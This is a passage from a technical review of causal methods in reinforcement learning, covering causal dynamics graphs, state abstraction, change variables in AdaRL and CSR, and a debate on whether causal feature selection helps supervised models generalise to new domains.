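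Delayed effects also violate the assumptions. A heater may not change a room's temperature until several steps after the agent switches it on. *Delay-Empowered Causal Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a method that looks for causes across a longer window of past steps.

### What CDL found and missed

Wang, Xiao and colleagues tested CDL in two main simulations. The chemical environment has ten objects, each with a position and one of five colours. When the agent recolours an object, others change colour too, according to a hidden causal graph. In the manipulation environment, a robot arm shares a table with a cube it can move, a fixed cube, a cube that drifts at random and three markers the arm can't touch. The causal graph for this environment has 552 possible arrows.

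CDL classified between 99.1% and 100% of the possible arrows correctly in the chemical environment and 90.2% in the manipulation environment. In the manipulation environment, however, it found only 61% of the arrows that exist. The reported scores imply that about a quarter of the possible arrows there are real, so an empty graph would have been about 75% accurate. CDL mostly missed the effects of the fixed and drifting cubes, which seldom touch the arm. The researchers also chose the final threshold for each trained model by comparing its graph with the true one, which would be unknown in a new environment.

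CDL and the dense models predicted about equally well on familiar states. The researchers created unfamiliar states by giving extreme values to irrelevant variables, and measured how well each model predicted the other variables. CDL's accuracy barely changed, while the dense models' accuracy fell by 60% to 90% in some complex environments.

In the chemical environment, positions had a standard deviation of about 0.01 in training and 1,000 in the test. A graph neural network that assumes every object may affect every other still matched CDL at a standard deviation of 100 on one of the three graphs, and at 10 on the other two. But in the manipulation environment, its predictions became far worse when the markers' positions had a standard deviation of only 1, about twice the distance from the centre of the table to its far edge.

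The agents then learned new tasks by training a reward predictor and planning with their existing dynamics models. CDL needed the fewest interactions to learn to lift and stack cubes. Its advantage was less clear on two easier tasks, matching colours and reaching a point. Each method had only three trained models. The dense agents also planned with less accurate dynamics on unfamiliar states, so the comparison doesn't separate the benefit of a smaller input from the benefit of more accurate dynamics.

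In another environment, objects of different weights push one another around a small grid. Every variable affects every other, so the correct causal graph is dense. Wang, Xiao and colleagues say causal learning has no advantage in this case.

### Adding the causes of reward

*Building Minimal and Reusable Causal State Abstractions for Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) introduced Causal Bisimulation Modeling (CBM), the successor to CDL. CBM can keep the moving target in its state abstraction and drop controllable variables that CDL keeps unnecessarily. For example, a robot that has to lift one of three blocks doesn't need the positions of the other two unless they get in the way.

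CBM applies the same test to the reward. It predicts the reward with and without each variable and keeps the variables whose omission makes the prediction worse. It then uses the dynamics graph to add the variables that affect those, directly or indirectly. Zhang and colleagues' linear algorithm seeks the same set by comparing several environments, whereas CBM needs only one environment. CBM reuses the dynamics graph across tasks, so for each new task it has to learn only which variables affect the reward.

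CBM's network predicts the next value by scoring many candidates and picking the best, rather than calculating the value directly. This suits robot manipulation, where a block stays still until the gripper touches it and then moves abruptly. In one comparison, the researchers gave both kinds of model the true causes of reward and measured the accuracy of each model's graph and the set of variables it selected.

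| | Direct prediction | Scoring candidates |
|---|---|---|
| Arrows, block environment | 87.5% | 90.5% |
| Variables selected for picking up a block | 53.2% | 95.7% |
| Variables selected for stacking | 59.6% | 95.7% |
| Arrows, tool environment | 82.6% | 85.5% |
| Variables selected for using a tool | 80.0% | 98.8% |

Improving the graph by three percentage points raised the accuracy of the selected set by 19 to 43 points. A single false arrow can make the set much less accurate, because it adds a variable along with everything that affects that variable.

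The main experiment covered the three manipulation tasks in the table and two simulated robots, Cheetah and Walker. The researchers added 20 distractors calculated from the agent's actions and 20 random ones. Every method trained its policy with SAC, so this experiment isolates the effect of the inputs better than CDL's did. An "oracle" agent received exactly the variables it needed, and another agent received all the variables. Each method had five training runs.

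The oracle learned fastest on every task, and CBM came close to it on Cheetah, Walker and the task of picking up a block. The benefit was largest on the hardest task, in which the robot must pull a distant block closer with an L-shaped tool and then put the block in a container. After 40,000 episodes, or 16 million steps, the agent with all the variables had learned only to grasp the tool. On Walker, almost every method reached a return of about 1,000 within 20,000 episodes.

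Unlike the agent that sees everything, CBM also resets its policy and retrains it on stored experience whenever its selected set of variables changes. Wang, Wang and colleagues cite earlier work in which such resets alone improved sample efficiency, so part of CBM's gain may come from the resets.

The researchers also replaced the irrelevant variables with random noise after training. CBM and the oracle kept roughly the same success rates on picking and stacking, but CDL did not because its policy still received the positions of irrelevant blocks.

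### A graph in place of a hidden cause

Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *DSAP*, apply causal graphs to agents that receive a goal along with the state. DSAP finds its graph by optimisation instead of testing each arrow separately. With recorded transitions in the rows of a matrix $X$ and the strengths of the arrows in a matrix $W$, it minimises

$$\frac{1}{2n}\|X-XW\|^2+\lambda\|W\|_1+\alpha\,h(W),$$

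where $n$ is the number of transitions. The first term is the prediction error, the second discourages unnecessary arrows, and the third penalises cycles. DSAP then passes the encoded state through the graph, averages the result over several sampled graphs, and also gives the graph to the policy.

The paper attributes poor generalisation partly to unobserved confounders. In its example, a robot trained to lift a cube has to lift a sphere, and the object's hidden shape influences both the state and the goal. DSAP adjusts for the learned graph as a stand-in for the shape.

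The theorem that DSAP can identify the correct graph assumes that all the state variables and the action are observable at all times. A sphere can roll out of a gripper that would hold a cube, so shape affects what happens next and belongs in the state. If shape is not among the observed variables, the theorem doesn't apply. Even if it is observed, the data contain no information about its effect when every training object is a cube.

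The problem may not be confounding. DSAP's policy observes the state and the goal and chooses its own actions, so it meets Schulte and Poupart's condition for learning the effects of actions without a separate causal model. A new shape is better described as a change of environment. The results are still relevant as a test of generalisation.

DSAP was tested in a version of the chemical environment called Chemistry, where the agent has to match the colours of five objects and two others are distractors. DSAP did better there than all the competing methods, and its lead was wider when the test changed the colours of some objects. The manipulation tasks were also altered: in Lift, the cube was replaced with a sphere; in Wipe, the table's friction was increased; and in Stack, an immovable block was added and the other blocks' shapes and colours were changed. The experiments also included three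 downstream tasks. The table gives success rates averaged over ten runs.

| Task | DSAP | DSAP with a wrong graph | DSAP without abstraction | CDL | CBM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lift, altered | 94.6% | 77.4% | 69.6% | 77.6% | 81.5% |
| Wipe, altered | 96.9% | 75.6% | 71.8% | 62.7% | 69.9% |
| Stack, altered | 89.9% | 81.3% | 58.3% | 59.9% | 65.8% |
| Reach | 92.8% | 74.5% | 71.9% | 94.8% | 88.6% |
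| Pick | 91.8% | 64.7% | 61.8% | 81.3% | 87.6% |
| Match | 85.4% | 59.5% | 50.9% | 71.6% | 70.4% |

The abstraction raised average success from 64% to 92%. With a deliberately wrong graph, the average was 72%, so most of the gain depended on having a good graph, but something else in the abstraction also helped.

*DSAP* presents the downstream tasks as a test of sample efficiency, but success rates don't measure how quickly a method learns. Neither did the final scores in Luo and colleagues' study. The table supports the claim that DSAP performs better on most of these tasks, though CDL has the highest success rate on Reach.

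### When the graph pays for itself

An agent that first learns a graph has to recover the cost of the data it used. Let $N_{\text{graph}}$ be the number of extra interactions needed for the graph, $n_{\text{full}}$ the number needed to learn a task with all the variables, and $n_{\text{abstract}}$ the number needed with the selected ones. The graph breaks even after

$$\frac{N_{\text{graph}}}{n_{\text{full}}-n_{\text{abstract}}}$$

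tasks. As an invented illustration, suppose the graph takes 300,000 transitions and saves 50,000 interactions per task. The agent breaks even after six tasks and saves data only from the seventh. If selection saves nothing on a typical task, the graph never pays for itself.

CDL's learning curves for new tasks begin after the agent has collected the data for its graph. The paper's list of settings gives 100,000 transitions for the chemical environment and 28.8 million for manipulation, although the text gives 1.8 million for a comparison of exploration policies in the same manipulation environment. To make up for this data collection over the three manipulation tasks, CDL would have to save 9.6 million interactions per task by the larger figure, or 600,000 by the smaller. The dense models were trained on the same transitions, so comparing them with CDL is fair, but the comparison doesn't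 show whether someone with no data should collect millions of transitions for a graph or start on the task directly.

For picking and stacking, CBM also started with a model trained on 2 million recorded transitions, the equivalent of 8,000 episodes. It learned the other three tasks from scratch and built its graph from the same experience that trained the policy, so $N_{\text{graph}}$ is zero for those tasks and their learning curves include every interaction used. The tool task is therefore the best evidence here that learning a causal graph can save interactions. Walker is an easy task, so there were few interactions to save.

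*DSAP* also learns its graph and policy together, but its success rates don't provide the numbers the rule needs.

Better exploration could reduce the data needed to learn the graph. CDL rewards the agent for visiting states where a prediction from all variables is more accurate than one from the current graph, since this suggests the graph is missing an arrow. With the same amount of data, however, graph accuracy was only slightly higher with this reward (90.2%) than with randomly chosen skills (89.1%). *Towards Empowerment Gain through Causal Structure Learning in Model-Based RL* (2025) also uses the learned graph to guide exploration. It reports perfect graphs for two of the chemical environments, but CDL had already learned nearly perfect graphs there with random actions.

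A test that takes fewer steps may be enough if the agent only needs to know which variables it can control. Liu and colleagues' method used 32,000 steps to find this out, so a single task that saves more than 32,000 steps makes up for it. By contrast, *Property-driven Causal Abstractions for Markov Decision Processes* (2026) presents a method that has to analyse the entire decision process before simplifying it, and suggests finding the causes in a small version of a problem and reusing them in larger ones.

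The rule assumes that the same graph holds for every task. If the dynamics changed, the agent would also have to relearn at least part of the graph.

### Getting the variables out of an image

*DSAP* calls its need for a ready-made list of variables its key limitation, and the CDL and CBM papers leave handling images to future work.

In *Learning Interactive World Model for Object-Centric Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a pretrained vision network turns the image into features, and a method called slot attention groups these into a fixed number of slots, ideally one per object. The model then divides each slot into properties that stay constant, such as colour, and those that change, such as position. At every time step it also estimates which objects are interacting. A policy chooses interactions as subgoals, such as the arm touching a kettle and then the kettle touching the stove.

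On a set of simulated household tasks called Libero, this agent succeeded 81% of the time. Connecting every object to every other in the interaction graph reduced success to 63%, and from 70% to 52% on new combinations of object properties. The graph matters to this system, but it also defines the policy's subgoals, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the drop came from worse predictions.

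The agent also learned faster than DreamerV3 and another general-purpose method, TD-MPC2, on Libero and a second household benchmark. Its vision network was pretrained on other images, which the interaction count does not include. According to the paper, the agent depends on a pretrained model to find objects, and its interaction models work mainly for kinds of objects that appeared in training. *Object-Centric World Models for Causality-Aware Reinforcement Learning* (2025) instead trains the object representations end to end.

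Zizhao Wang describes another way to find the variables, by looking for parts of a scene that move independently. His factored latent action model infers a separate hidden action for each part of a video. When two figures always make the same moves and the model has few slots, it puts both in one slot. A causal graph built on those slots could not represent an effect that only one of the figures has. If one object ends up in two slots, the two may carry the same information, and CDL's test could delete the arrows from both.

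### Arrows that depend on the situation

CDL's graph contains every influence that is possible anywhere in the environment, but many of them are active only sometimes. For example, a robot's hand affects a cup while holding it, but not from across the room. *Fine-Grained Causal Dynamics Learning with Quantization for Improving Robustness in Reinforcement Learning* (Hwang, Kwak and colleagues, 2024) tested the effect of leaving this distinction out of a model.

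FCDL sorts states and actions into 16 groups and learns a separate graph for each group, while training the model to predict accurately with few arrows in each graph. The test used a modified chemical environment in which the first object, when red, alone determines the colours of the others. Otherwise, all the objects earlier in the graph matter. During the test, the first object was always red, and the agent received false readings for two other objects, which a correct model should ignore.

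| Model | Prediction accuracy, familiar | Prediction accuracy, false readings | Reward, familiar | Reward, false readings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dense network | 88% | 31% | 19.0 | 6.5 |
| CDL | 89% | 36% | 19.0 | 9.4 |
| True overall graph | 90% | 34% | 19.6 | 7.8 |
| FCDL | 89% | 66% | 19.3 | 15.3 |

Guessing among five colours would be right 20% of the time. Even a model given the true overall graph did little better than the dense network, so CDL's difficulty came from using a single graph for all situations, not from an inaccurate graph. Such a graph includes arrows that are inactive in this situation, and these let the false readings affect the prediction.

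A model could also infer a new graph at every moment, as *Causal Process Models* (2025) does from the current visual state. But it then has to choose the right arrows in states unlike any it has seen. When Hwang and colleagues compared FCDL with an earlier method that infers a graph for each state, the earlier method was only 42% accurate with two false readings. FCDL's groups were more reliable, though its results varied considerably between runs. FCDL also takes the state variables as given.

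### Arrows that should not have been deleted

More training can't make up for the loss of a variable that the agent needs. A threshold on average usefulness tends to delete arrows from variables that matter only rarely. Suppose, as an illustration, that an obstacle stops the arm in one step out of 500, and that no other variable gives a warning. In the other steps the arm moves normally. Knowing where the obstacle is makes the outcome certain, but the conditional mutual information is only

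$$-0.002\ln 0.002-0.998\ln 0.998\approx 0.014.$$

CBM's threshold is 0.02, so it would delete the arrow even with perfect estimates and unlimited data of this kind. Lowering the threshold would keep this arrow but also more false ones. The CBM paper reports that its scoring models tend to miss necessary dependencies that rarely occur, while direct prediction produces more spurious ones. When CBM learns the dynamics during the task, it keeps updating the graph, so unlike a method that fixes the graph before training, it can restore an arrow if its policy later encounters the obstacle more often.

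*Learning Causal Structure Distributions for Robust Planning* (Murillo-González, Xu and Liu, 2025) introduces CADY, a model that learns a distribution over causal graphs rather than a single graph. CADY first trains a network that uses every input for every prediction. It then estimates how much each input contributes to each prediction and converts this into a probability that the corresponding arrow exists. A second network samples a new graph from these probabilities for each prediction. No probability can reach 0 or 1, so CADY never deletes an arrow. A planner's simulated futures therefore reflect several plausible graphs.

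The probabilities still depend on what the first network learned. Murillo-González and colleagues acknowledge that their measure of contribution was not designed as a test of causality. In the room with the timer, if the first network relied on the television to predict the target, the arrow from the television to the target would get a high probability, and sampling many graphs would not correct the mistake.

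## Relearning only what has changed in a new environment

The best command for a robot arm depends on how strong its motor is, and no choice of features removes this dependence. An agent can instead treat the motor's strength as an unknown number, learn in advance how the best policy depends on it, and estimate it on each new arm. A change variable is a number like this, which stays constant within one environment but can differ between environments. The scale $k$ in the two-sensor example is also a change variable.

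Huang, Feng and colleagues (2021) point out in *AdaRL* another drawback of relying only on what environments share. The shared part may shrink as the agent trains in more environments, leaving the agent with less information it can use.

Estimating a few numbers is enough only if environments differ in few ways. A causal model splits the probability of everything that happens into separate mechanisms, which Deng and colleagues write as

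$$P(V_1,\dots,V_n)=\prod_i P(V_i\mid \text{direct causes of }V_i).$$

A new environment is assumed to change only a few of these factors, which is often called the sparse mechanism shift assumption. It depends on splitting the model in the causal direction. Suppose the batteries under the target are weaker in a new room. Only the distribution of battery levels changes, and the rule from battery level to speed stays the same. A model that started with the target's speed and inferred the battery level from it would have to change both of its factors.

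### One number for friction

Suppose the arm's tip slides along a rail, with position $x$, velocity $v$ and motor command $a$. Every tenth of a second,

$$x'=x+0.1v,\qquad v'=v+0.1(a-\mu v)+\text{noise},$$

where $\mu$ is the friction. The agent has practised on several rails and has a policy that takes $x$, $v$ and $\mu$ as inputs. On a new rail, only $\mu$ is unknown, and each step gives an estimate of it:

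$$\hat\mu=\frac{a-(v'-v)/0.1}{v}.$$

If the noise has a standard deviation of 0.02 and the arm moves at a speed of 1, the agent can estimate $\mu$ to within about 0.2 from one step, and to within about 0.02 by averaging 100 steps. This takes ten seconds of movement and no rewards. An agent without this model would have to adjust a whole policy network by trial and error.

The arm does have to move, since an arm at rest gives no information about friction. The agent has also already used samples to practice on the other rails.

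### How AdaRL estimates the change

AdaRL applies this idea when nobody has written down the equations. It models each hidden state variable as

$$s_{i,t}=f_i\big(c_i\odot s_{t-1},\; b_i\,a_{t-1},\; m_i\odot\theta^s,\;\text{noise}\big).$$

The masks $c_i$, $b_i$ and $m_i$ are binary, and multiplying by them removes every input that doesn't affect variable $i$, so they encode the arrows of the causal graph. The change variables $\theta^s$ describe how the dynamics differ between environments. Similar equations generate the observation, with change variables $\theta^o$, and the reward, with $\theta^r$. All environments share the functions and masks and differ only in $\theta$. If an arrow exists in just one environment, the mask includes it and $\theta$ can switch it off in the others.

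AdaRL selects the state variables that are relevant to the reward, and keeps any change variable that affects the reward or one of those state variables. The policy does not need $\theta^o$, which describes changes in how states produce observations. For example, a new colour scheme in CartPole changes how the agent should infer the state from the screen, but not which way it should push the cart in a given state.

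The full procedure is:

1. The agent acts at random in several training environments.
2. AdaRL fits one model to all the data. The training objective rewards accurate reconstruction and prediction of images and rewards, and penalises unnecessary arrows and differences in $\theta$ between environments.
3. It uses the masks to select the relevant state and change variables.
4. It trains one policy in all the training environments at once, with the selected variables as inputs.
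5. In a new environment, it records a little data, estimates $\theta$ with everything else frozen, and runs the policy without further training.

Huang and colleagues tested this on CartPole with altered gravity, cart mass or both. In the gravity tests, the agent trained at values of 5, 10, 20, 30 and 40, and was then tested at 15, within the training range, and at 55, beyond it. Two of the competing methods, PEARL and CAVIA, come from meta-learning, in which an agent trains on many tasks so that it can adapt quickly to a new one. Neither learns a causal graph. PEARL infers a vector of numbers, called a context, from recent experience and gives it to the policy, according to *Context Representation via Action-Free Transformer encoder-decoder for Meta Reinforcement Learning* (2025). CAVIA adjusts a small set of context parameters.

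The table averages the scores that Huang and colleagues list for six new environments, each over 30 runs. The agents received the true state variables instead of images.

| Method | 20 target samples | 50 target samples | 10,000 target samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| One fixed policy for all environments | 445 | 521 | 608 |
| CAVIA | 973 | 1,128 | 1,264 |
| PEARL | 996 | 1,077 | 1,384 |
| AdaRL without masks | 1,019 | 1,159 | 1,306 |
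| AdaRL | 1,223 | 1,351 | 1,501 |

An agent trained entirely in each new environment averaged a score of 1,698. With 50 samples, AdaRL reached about 80% of that, compared with 31% for the fixed policy.

The version without masks still has change variables but lets everything affect everything else. With 50 samples, it beats the fixed policy by 638 points and full AdaRL does so by 830, so about three quarters of the gain comes from having change variables. The masks add the remaining 192 points. They help about as much with 10,000 target samples as with 20, which suggests that they improve the model or policy during training rather than speed up estimation in the new environment. All four state variables in CartPole eventually affect the reward, so the masks had no irrelevant inputs to remove.

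The pattern was similar in Pong, where the agent saw images and the environments differed in orientation, colour, size or noise. With 50 samples, the average score over eight new environments was 6.8 for the fixed policy, 14.9 for AdaRL without masks, 17.8 for AdaRL and 14.1 for Meta-Q-learning, another meta-learning method.

AdaRL outperforms competing methods less reliably when target data are plentiful. With 10,000 samples and the heaviest cart, PEARL scored 1,295 and AdaRL 1,264. In the image version of CartPole, a method that groups states by similar behaviour scored 457 at the highest gravity, against AdaRL's 411. Even with only 50 samples, most of AdaRL's advantages were not statistically significant when Pong's reward function changed.

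### What the 50 samples leave out

The figure of 50 target samples excludes the data from the training environments. In CartPole, Huang and colleagues collected 10,000 runs of 40 steps for each setting, so five gravities took 2 million steps, not counting any needed to train the policy. Like the data for a causal graph, these steps are worth collecting only if the agent meets enough new environments. It is also unclear how large a sample is. The target data consist of "a few rollouts", so if one sample is a whole run of 40 steps, 50 samples are 2,000 steps.

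The researchers also chose the number of change variables for each kind of change: one for image size, two for rotation and three for colour. A robot in an unfamiliar building would not have this information. Meta-learning methods usually train on many tasks, so having only five training settings may also have put them at a disadvantage. In a test with 20 training tasks, where a simulated cheetah had to run at different speeds, AdaRL scored −81.7 and CAVIA −86.5 after 50,000 target samples.

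Huang and colleagues prove a bound on how far the learned value function can be from the best one in a new environment, on a scale from 0 to 1. One term depends on the number of training environments $n$:

$$\sqrt{\frac{D+\log(2n/\delta)}{2(n-1)}}.$$

$D$ measures how far the learned distribution of change variables is from the one assumed beforehand, and $\delta$ is the permitted probability of failure. With $D=0$, $\delta=0.05$ and five environments, this term alone is 0.81, so the bound guarantees very little. Reducing the term to 0.1 takes about 500 environments, and more data from the same five would not reduce it. Fewer change variables usually make $D$ smaller, which is the theoretical reason to keep $\theta$ compact.

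### When the model has no variable for what is new

AdaRL can't describe a new enemy in CoinRun by adjusting $\theta$ if its model has no variable for the enemy's position. Yang, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Generalizable Reinforcement Learning via Causality-Guided Self-Adaptive Representations*, deal with this in a method called CSR. It adds masks and change variables to Dreamer's world model and takes environments one after another:

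1. In a new environment, CSR freezes the model and adjusts only $\theta$.
2. It measures the error in predicting the next observation, and compares it with the error the model had at the end of training in the first environment.
3. If the new error is lower, CSR keeps the model and runs the old policy with the new $\theta$.
4. Otherwise, it adds state variables, trains the enlarged model and continues training the old policy.
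5. During this training, a penalty pushes unnecessary mask entries to zero. CSR sets aside variables with no remaining role, but can use them again in later environments.

A small reinforcement-learning problem determines how many variables to add. Its reward is the reduction in prediction error, minus 0.01 for each new variable.

The test in step 2 covers the whole observation, so a small, deadly enemy may raise the error less than a harmless change of scenery. In the experiments, the test worked because new variables typically raised the error at least tenfold.

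CSR's pruning is also weaker than AdaRL's, because CSR keeps any variable that affects the reward, another state variable or the observation. The television behind the workbench affects the observation, so CSR would keep it. Yang and colleagues call the result a minimal sufficient set of variables, but by their definition it can include anything visible.

CSR was tested on four versions of CartPole in sequence, with images as input. The second version changed gravity and cart mass. The third added friction that varied during the episode. The colour of the track showed the level of friction. The fourth added more choices of force. An episode lasts at most 500 steps, so 500 is a perfect score.

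| Version | Dreamer | AdaRL | CSR | Steps CSR needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 500 | 500 | 500 | 50,000 |
| New gravity and mass | 398 | 468 | 500 | 2,000 |
| Varying friction | 312 | 410 | 500 | 4,000 |
| More forces | 356 | 408 | 500 | 10,000 |

CSR needed one twenty-fifth as many steps for the second version as for the original. AdaRL took 4,000 steps to adapt to the second version and did not adapt successfully to the two later versions within the training limit. These step counts measure few-shot transfer directly.

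Friction is a new state variable here because it varies within the environment, and $\theta$ has to stay constant within an environment. On the arm's rail, friction did not vary, so it was a change variable. *Curious Causality-Seeking Agents Learn Meta Causal World* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2025) makes the related point that a mechanism that seems to change may be a fixed one that the agent only partly observes. Its agent therefore learns several causal graphs and infers from a hidden state which one applies.

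In CoinRun, CSR trained on 500 levels and then moved to harder ones with new enemies. It always enlarged its model, adding an average of 6.8 variables. It learned faster than the competing methods, and its reconstructed images showed the new enemies, while those of Dreamer and AdaRL did not. The coin stayed at the end of each level, so the experiment doesn't test whether the agent pursues the coin or merely runs to the right. Yang and colleagues suggest that a causal world model could help with that problem, but did not test this.

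The Atari results are less clear. Each agent played a sequence of four versions of a game, with different modes and difficulty levels.

| Game | Dreamer | AdaRL | CSR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alien | 1,010 | 1,148 | 1,587 |
| Bank Heist | 1,314 | 1,285 | 1,454 |
| Crazy Climber | 68,027 | 62,565 | 88,307 |
| Gopher | 5,607 | 5,360 | 6,719 |
| Pong | 18.0 | 17.6 | 19.6 |

CSR has the highest average in every game, but each method had only five runs, and its lead is large compared with the variation between runs only in Alien. AdaRL did slightly worse than Dreamer in four of the five games, although Dreamer has neither masks nor change variables. Change variables evidently helped little when a new mode altered the game in ways the model could not represent.

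Without its masks, CSR learned more slowly on Atari and earned lower rewards. Searching for the number of new variables worked better than choosing it at random or fixing it in advance, but the search is slow because each candidate number requires separate training. On CartPole, CSR added four variables on average even though friction is a single quantity, so the new variables need not correspond to physical causes. The added variables also make the network larger. A version of Dreamer with the same number of extra units, trained the same way, would show how much of CSR's lead comes from size alone.

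### Causal structure or extra context

*Meta-Reinforcement Learning with Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that a policy with no information about the current environment has to learn one average behaviour for all environments. Any input that identifies the environment can improve on that. The paper's method infers a context at every step by learning to recover actions and predict the next features, without a causal graph. It helped a simulated humanoid follow recorded movements better under both familiar and unfamiliar dynamics. *Temporal Consistency Improves Generalization in Contextual Offline Meta Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also reports better results on unseen tasks from a world model with a learned context, and concludes that predictive features are enough for this kind of generalisation.

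These results agree with AdaRL's ablation, in which the context provided most of the gain. They don't rule out a further benefit from causal structure, because the experiments didn't compare either method with a version that used a causal graph.

Feng, Huang and colleagues (2022) made a more direct comparison in *Factored Adaptation for Non-Stationary Reinforcement Learning*. They extended AdaRL so that its change variables could vary over time, as when wind rises and falls, and compared it with four methods that encode all changes in one shared vector. All the agents trained their policies with SAC. The new method earned higher returns, and when the researchers removed its components one at a time, removing the factored representation made the largest difference. The method also needed fewer hidden features than the others to reach a good policy.

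One of their results is harder to attribute to causal structure. In a task where a robot arm inserts a peg using camera images, the new method's best average return was 18.0, compared with 12.5 for the strongest competitor. Only the target's location changed in this task, so the advantage is unlikely to come from separating several changes. The competitors' scores also came from an earlier paper.

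Removing a mask makes a model denser as well as less causal, so a better control would use a wrong graph with equally few arrows. *Learning Implicit Causal World Models from Multi-Agent Demonstrations* (2026) comes close by perturbing the learned mask while keeping sparsity and model size similar. Transfer became much worse, so it mattered there which arrows the model used, not only how many.

Ordinary fine-tuning can also be faster when less has changed. *Self-adapting Robotic Agents through Online Continual Reinforcement Learning with World Model Feedback* (2026) describes an agent based on DreamerV3 that resumes training when conditions change. The agent needed about 10,000 steps to adapt to one isolated change in a real model car's dynamics, and about 40,000 to move from a simulated car to the real one. It had no causal graph to identify which mechanism had changed. AdaRL needed far fewer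 samples, only 50, but the tasks are too different for a direct comparison, and AdaRL had already been trained under several versions of the same change.

da Costa Cunha and colleagues chose suitable baselines for separating these explanations. They compared causal transfer between plain and distracting images with zero-shot transfer, fine-tuning of the whole network and adaptation of the encoder alone. They emphasise that a little target data significantly improved on zero-shot performance. But that improvement could come simply from having target data, so the comparison with the two non-causal forms of adaptation is the one that bears on causal structure.

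### Many changes, or changes nobody can identify

Each additional change adds at least one unknown and makes the recorded data harder to interpret. In AdaRL's experiment with 50 samples, the agent reached 89% of the score of an agent trained in the new environment when gravity changed within the training range, and 84% when mass did. When both changed together, it reached 72%. Outside the training range, it reached between 71% and 73% when either changed alone, and changing both did not lower the score further.

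Separate change variables may work better than one shared vector when several things change at once. Feng and colleagues changed wind, gravity and target speed together for a simulated cheetah, and their method still outperformed the shared-vector methods. But if nearly every mechanism changes, little can be reused. *Learning Implicit Causal World Models from Multi-Agent Demonstrations* found that transfer helped only when the underlying mechanisms were preserved and the changes were limited in strength. Very strong changes corrupted what the model had learned.

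Some changes can't be distinguished from the data. Suppose the arm's acceleration is $qa/m$, where $a$ is the command, $q$ is the motor's strength and $m$ is the arm's mass. An arm with $q=1$ and $m=1$ moves exactly like one with $q=2$ and $m=2$, so no amount of data on free movement can distinguish them. This doesn't matter while the arm moves freely, but if it has to push a load of mass 1, the same command accelerates the first arm at $0.5a$ and the second at about $0.67a$. An agent that learned the wrong pair of values will push too hard or too gently.

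The theoretical guarantees are limited. Feng and colleagues prove that when the change variables are hidden, the data are enough to identify which state variables' dynamics have changed and whether the reward function has changed, but not the individual change variables or how they affect one another. They assume that the agent observes the state variables, so the result doesn't cover camera images. Yang and colleagues prove that CSR can recover changes in the dynamics when they are linear. In their non-linear simulations, the estimates still rose or fell steadily with the true values, which is enough for a policy that has learned to use them.

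Their theorem requires that each newly added variable can be worked out from the current observation and reward. The coloured track in CartPole meets this condition because the agent can see how much friction to expect. On an ordinary floor, friction may be invisible, so the agent would have to infer it from how the cart moves over several steps.

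## Whether causal selection beats using all features and more varied data

Someone building a controller can skip causal selection and either give the network every input, with training setting the weight on each, or vary the training data until spurious features stop predicting anything. Neither option needs a causal graph, so a causal method is worth the extra work only if it beats both.

### Sixteen tables of data

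The broadest test of the first option comes from supervised prediction, where a model learns from labelled examples and takes no actions. *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?* (Nastl and Hardt, 2024) compared sets of features on 16 tasks, such as predicting diabetes, unemployment and death in hospital. The data for each task come from several domains, the supervised counterpart of environments. For diabetes, the domains are racial groups.

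They consulted published research and a medical practitioner, and sorted the columns of each table by their relation to the outcome:

| Group | Criterion | Example for diabetes |
|---|---|---|
| Causal | Almost certainly affects the outcome, and the reverse is hard to argue | Education |
| Arguably causal | All the causal features, plus any that plausibly affect the outcome, even if the outcome also affects them | Obesity |
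| Anti-causal | The outcome almost certainly affects the feature | High blood pressure |

They then trained about 42,000 models on the different feature sets and tested them in domains absent from training. Models with all the features had the highest accuracy, within statistical error, in all 16 tasks, in both familiar and new domains. Models with the arguably causal features also beat those with the strict causal set in all 16.

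Causal features did not reduce the drop in accuracy from familiar domains to new ones. In seven tasks, the drop was significantly smaller with all the features. The causal set had the smaller drop only for hospital deaths, where its models predicted the more common outcome for everyone. Five tasks had anti-causal features, which are effects of the outcome, as symptoms are effects of an illness. Adding these to the causal features improved accuracy in new domains in all five.

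On the eight tasks with enough training domains, IRM and four related methods never beat ordinary models trained on the arguably causal features. Nastl and Hardt report results for invariant causal prediction on six tasks, and it selected features in only one.

The causal sets were often tiny, which put the causal models at a disadvantage. In two hospital tasks, they held 5 of 7,491 columns, and in seven of the 16 tasks the causal models essentially predicted the majority outcome. The theory also guarantees only that a causal predictor has the smallest worst-case error when the features can change by any amount and the rule for the outcome stays fixed, which is less than people often expect. A move from one racial group to another is a much milder change, and under mild changes a predictor that uses all the features can easily have lower error than a causal one.

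### The unstable causes

Machlanski, Riley and colleagues (2025) replied in *A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization*. For three of the tasks with the largest gaps, they checked how much each column's relation to the outcome changed between domains. It changed most for several columns labelled causal, including place of birth and race in the income prediction task, and barely changed for many of the non-causal columns. The full model therefore had stable predictors that the causal model lacked. Machlanski and colleagues conclude that the causal labels were wrong or that there were unmeasured confounders.

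They also built an example in which causal selection wins. The outcome is

$$y = ax + s\,\mathbf b^\top\mathbf r + \text{noise},$$

where $x$ is the causal feature, $\mathbf r$ holds the others, and $s=1$ in training. With $s=1$ in the test, the model with all the features did better. With $s=-1$, the model with only $x$ did better.

If the features are independent and each has variance 1, the full model's squared error exceeds the noise by $(1-s)^2\|\mathbf b\|^2$, and the causal model's by $s^2\|\mathbf b\|^2$. The causal model has lower error only when $s$ is below 0.5, which means the other features must lose more than half of their effect. The equation also generates $y$ from $\mathbf r$, so on a plain reading $\mathbf r$ is a cause of $y$ whose effect changes, and the example demonstrates the value of stable features more than of causal ones.

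The reply shows that the theory's main assumption failed in these tasks, which explains Nastl and Hardt's result and means it doesn't refute the theory. But Machlanski and colleagues identified the unstable columns by comparing domains, and a designer choosing features has no data from the new domain. Nastl and Hardt's practical finding, that expert knowledge of causes was a poor guide to what would transfer, still holds for tables like these.

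Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues (2025), in *When Shift Happens*, develop the explanation based on confounders. A state's economic policy, for example, may affect both household income and who receives food stamps. The relation between the two then differs from state to state, even though income is a cause. A non-causal column that reflects the policy helps the model adjust. Their average accuracies in new domains show how much each group of features adds:

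| Method | Causal | Arguably causal | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost (decision trees) | 69.9% | 76.7% | 77.0% |
| Ordinary neural network | 69.7% | 73.8% | 73.3% |
| Group DRO (minimises the worst domain's error) | 69.6% | 73.5% | 72.3% |
| IRM | 61.2% | 63.0% | 64.9% |

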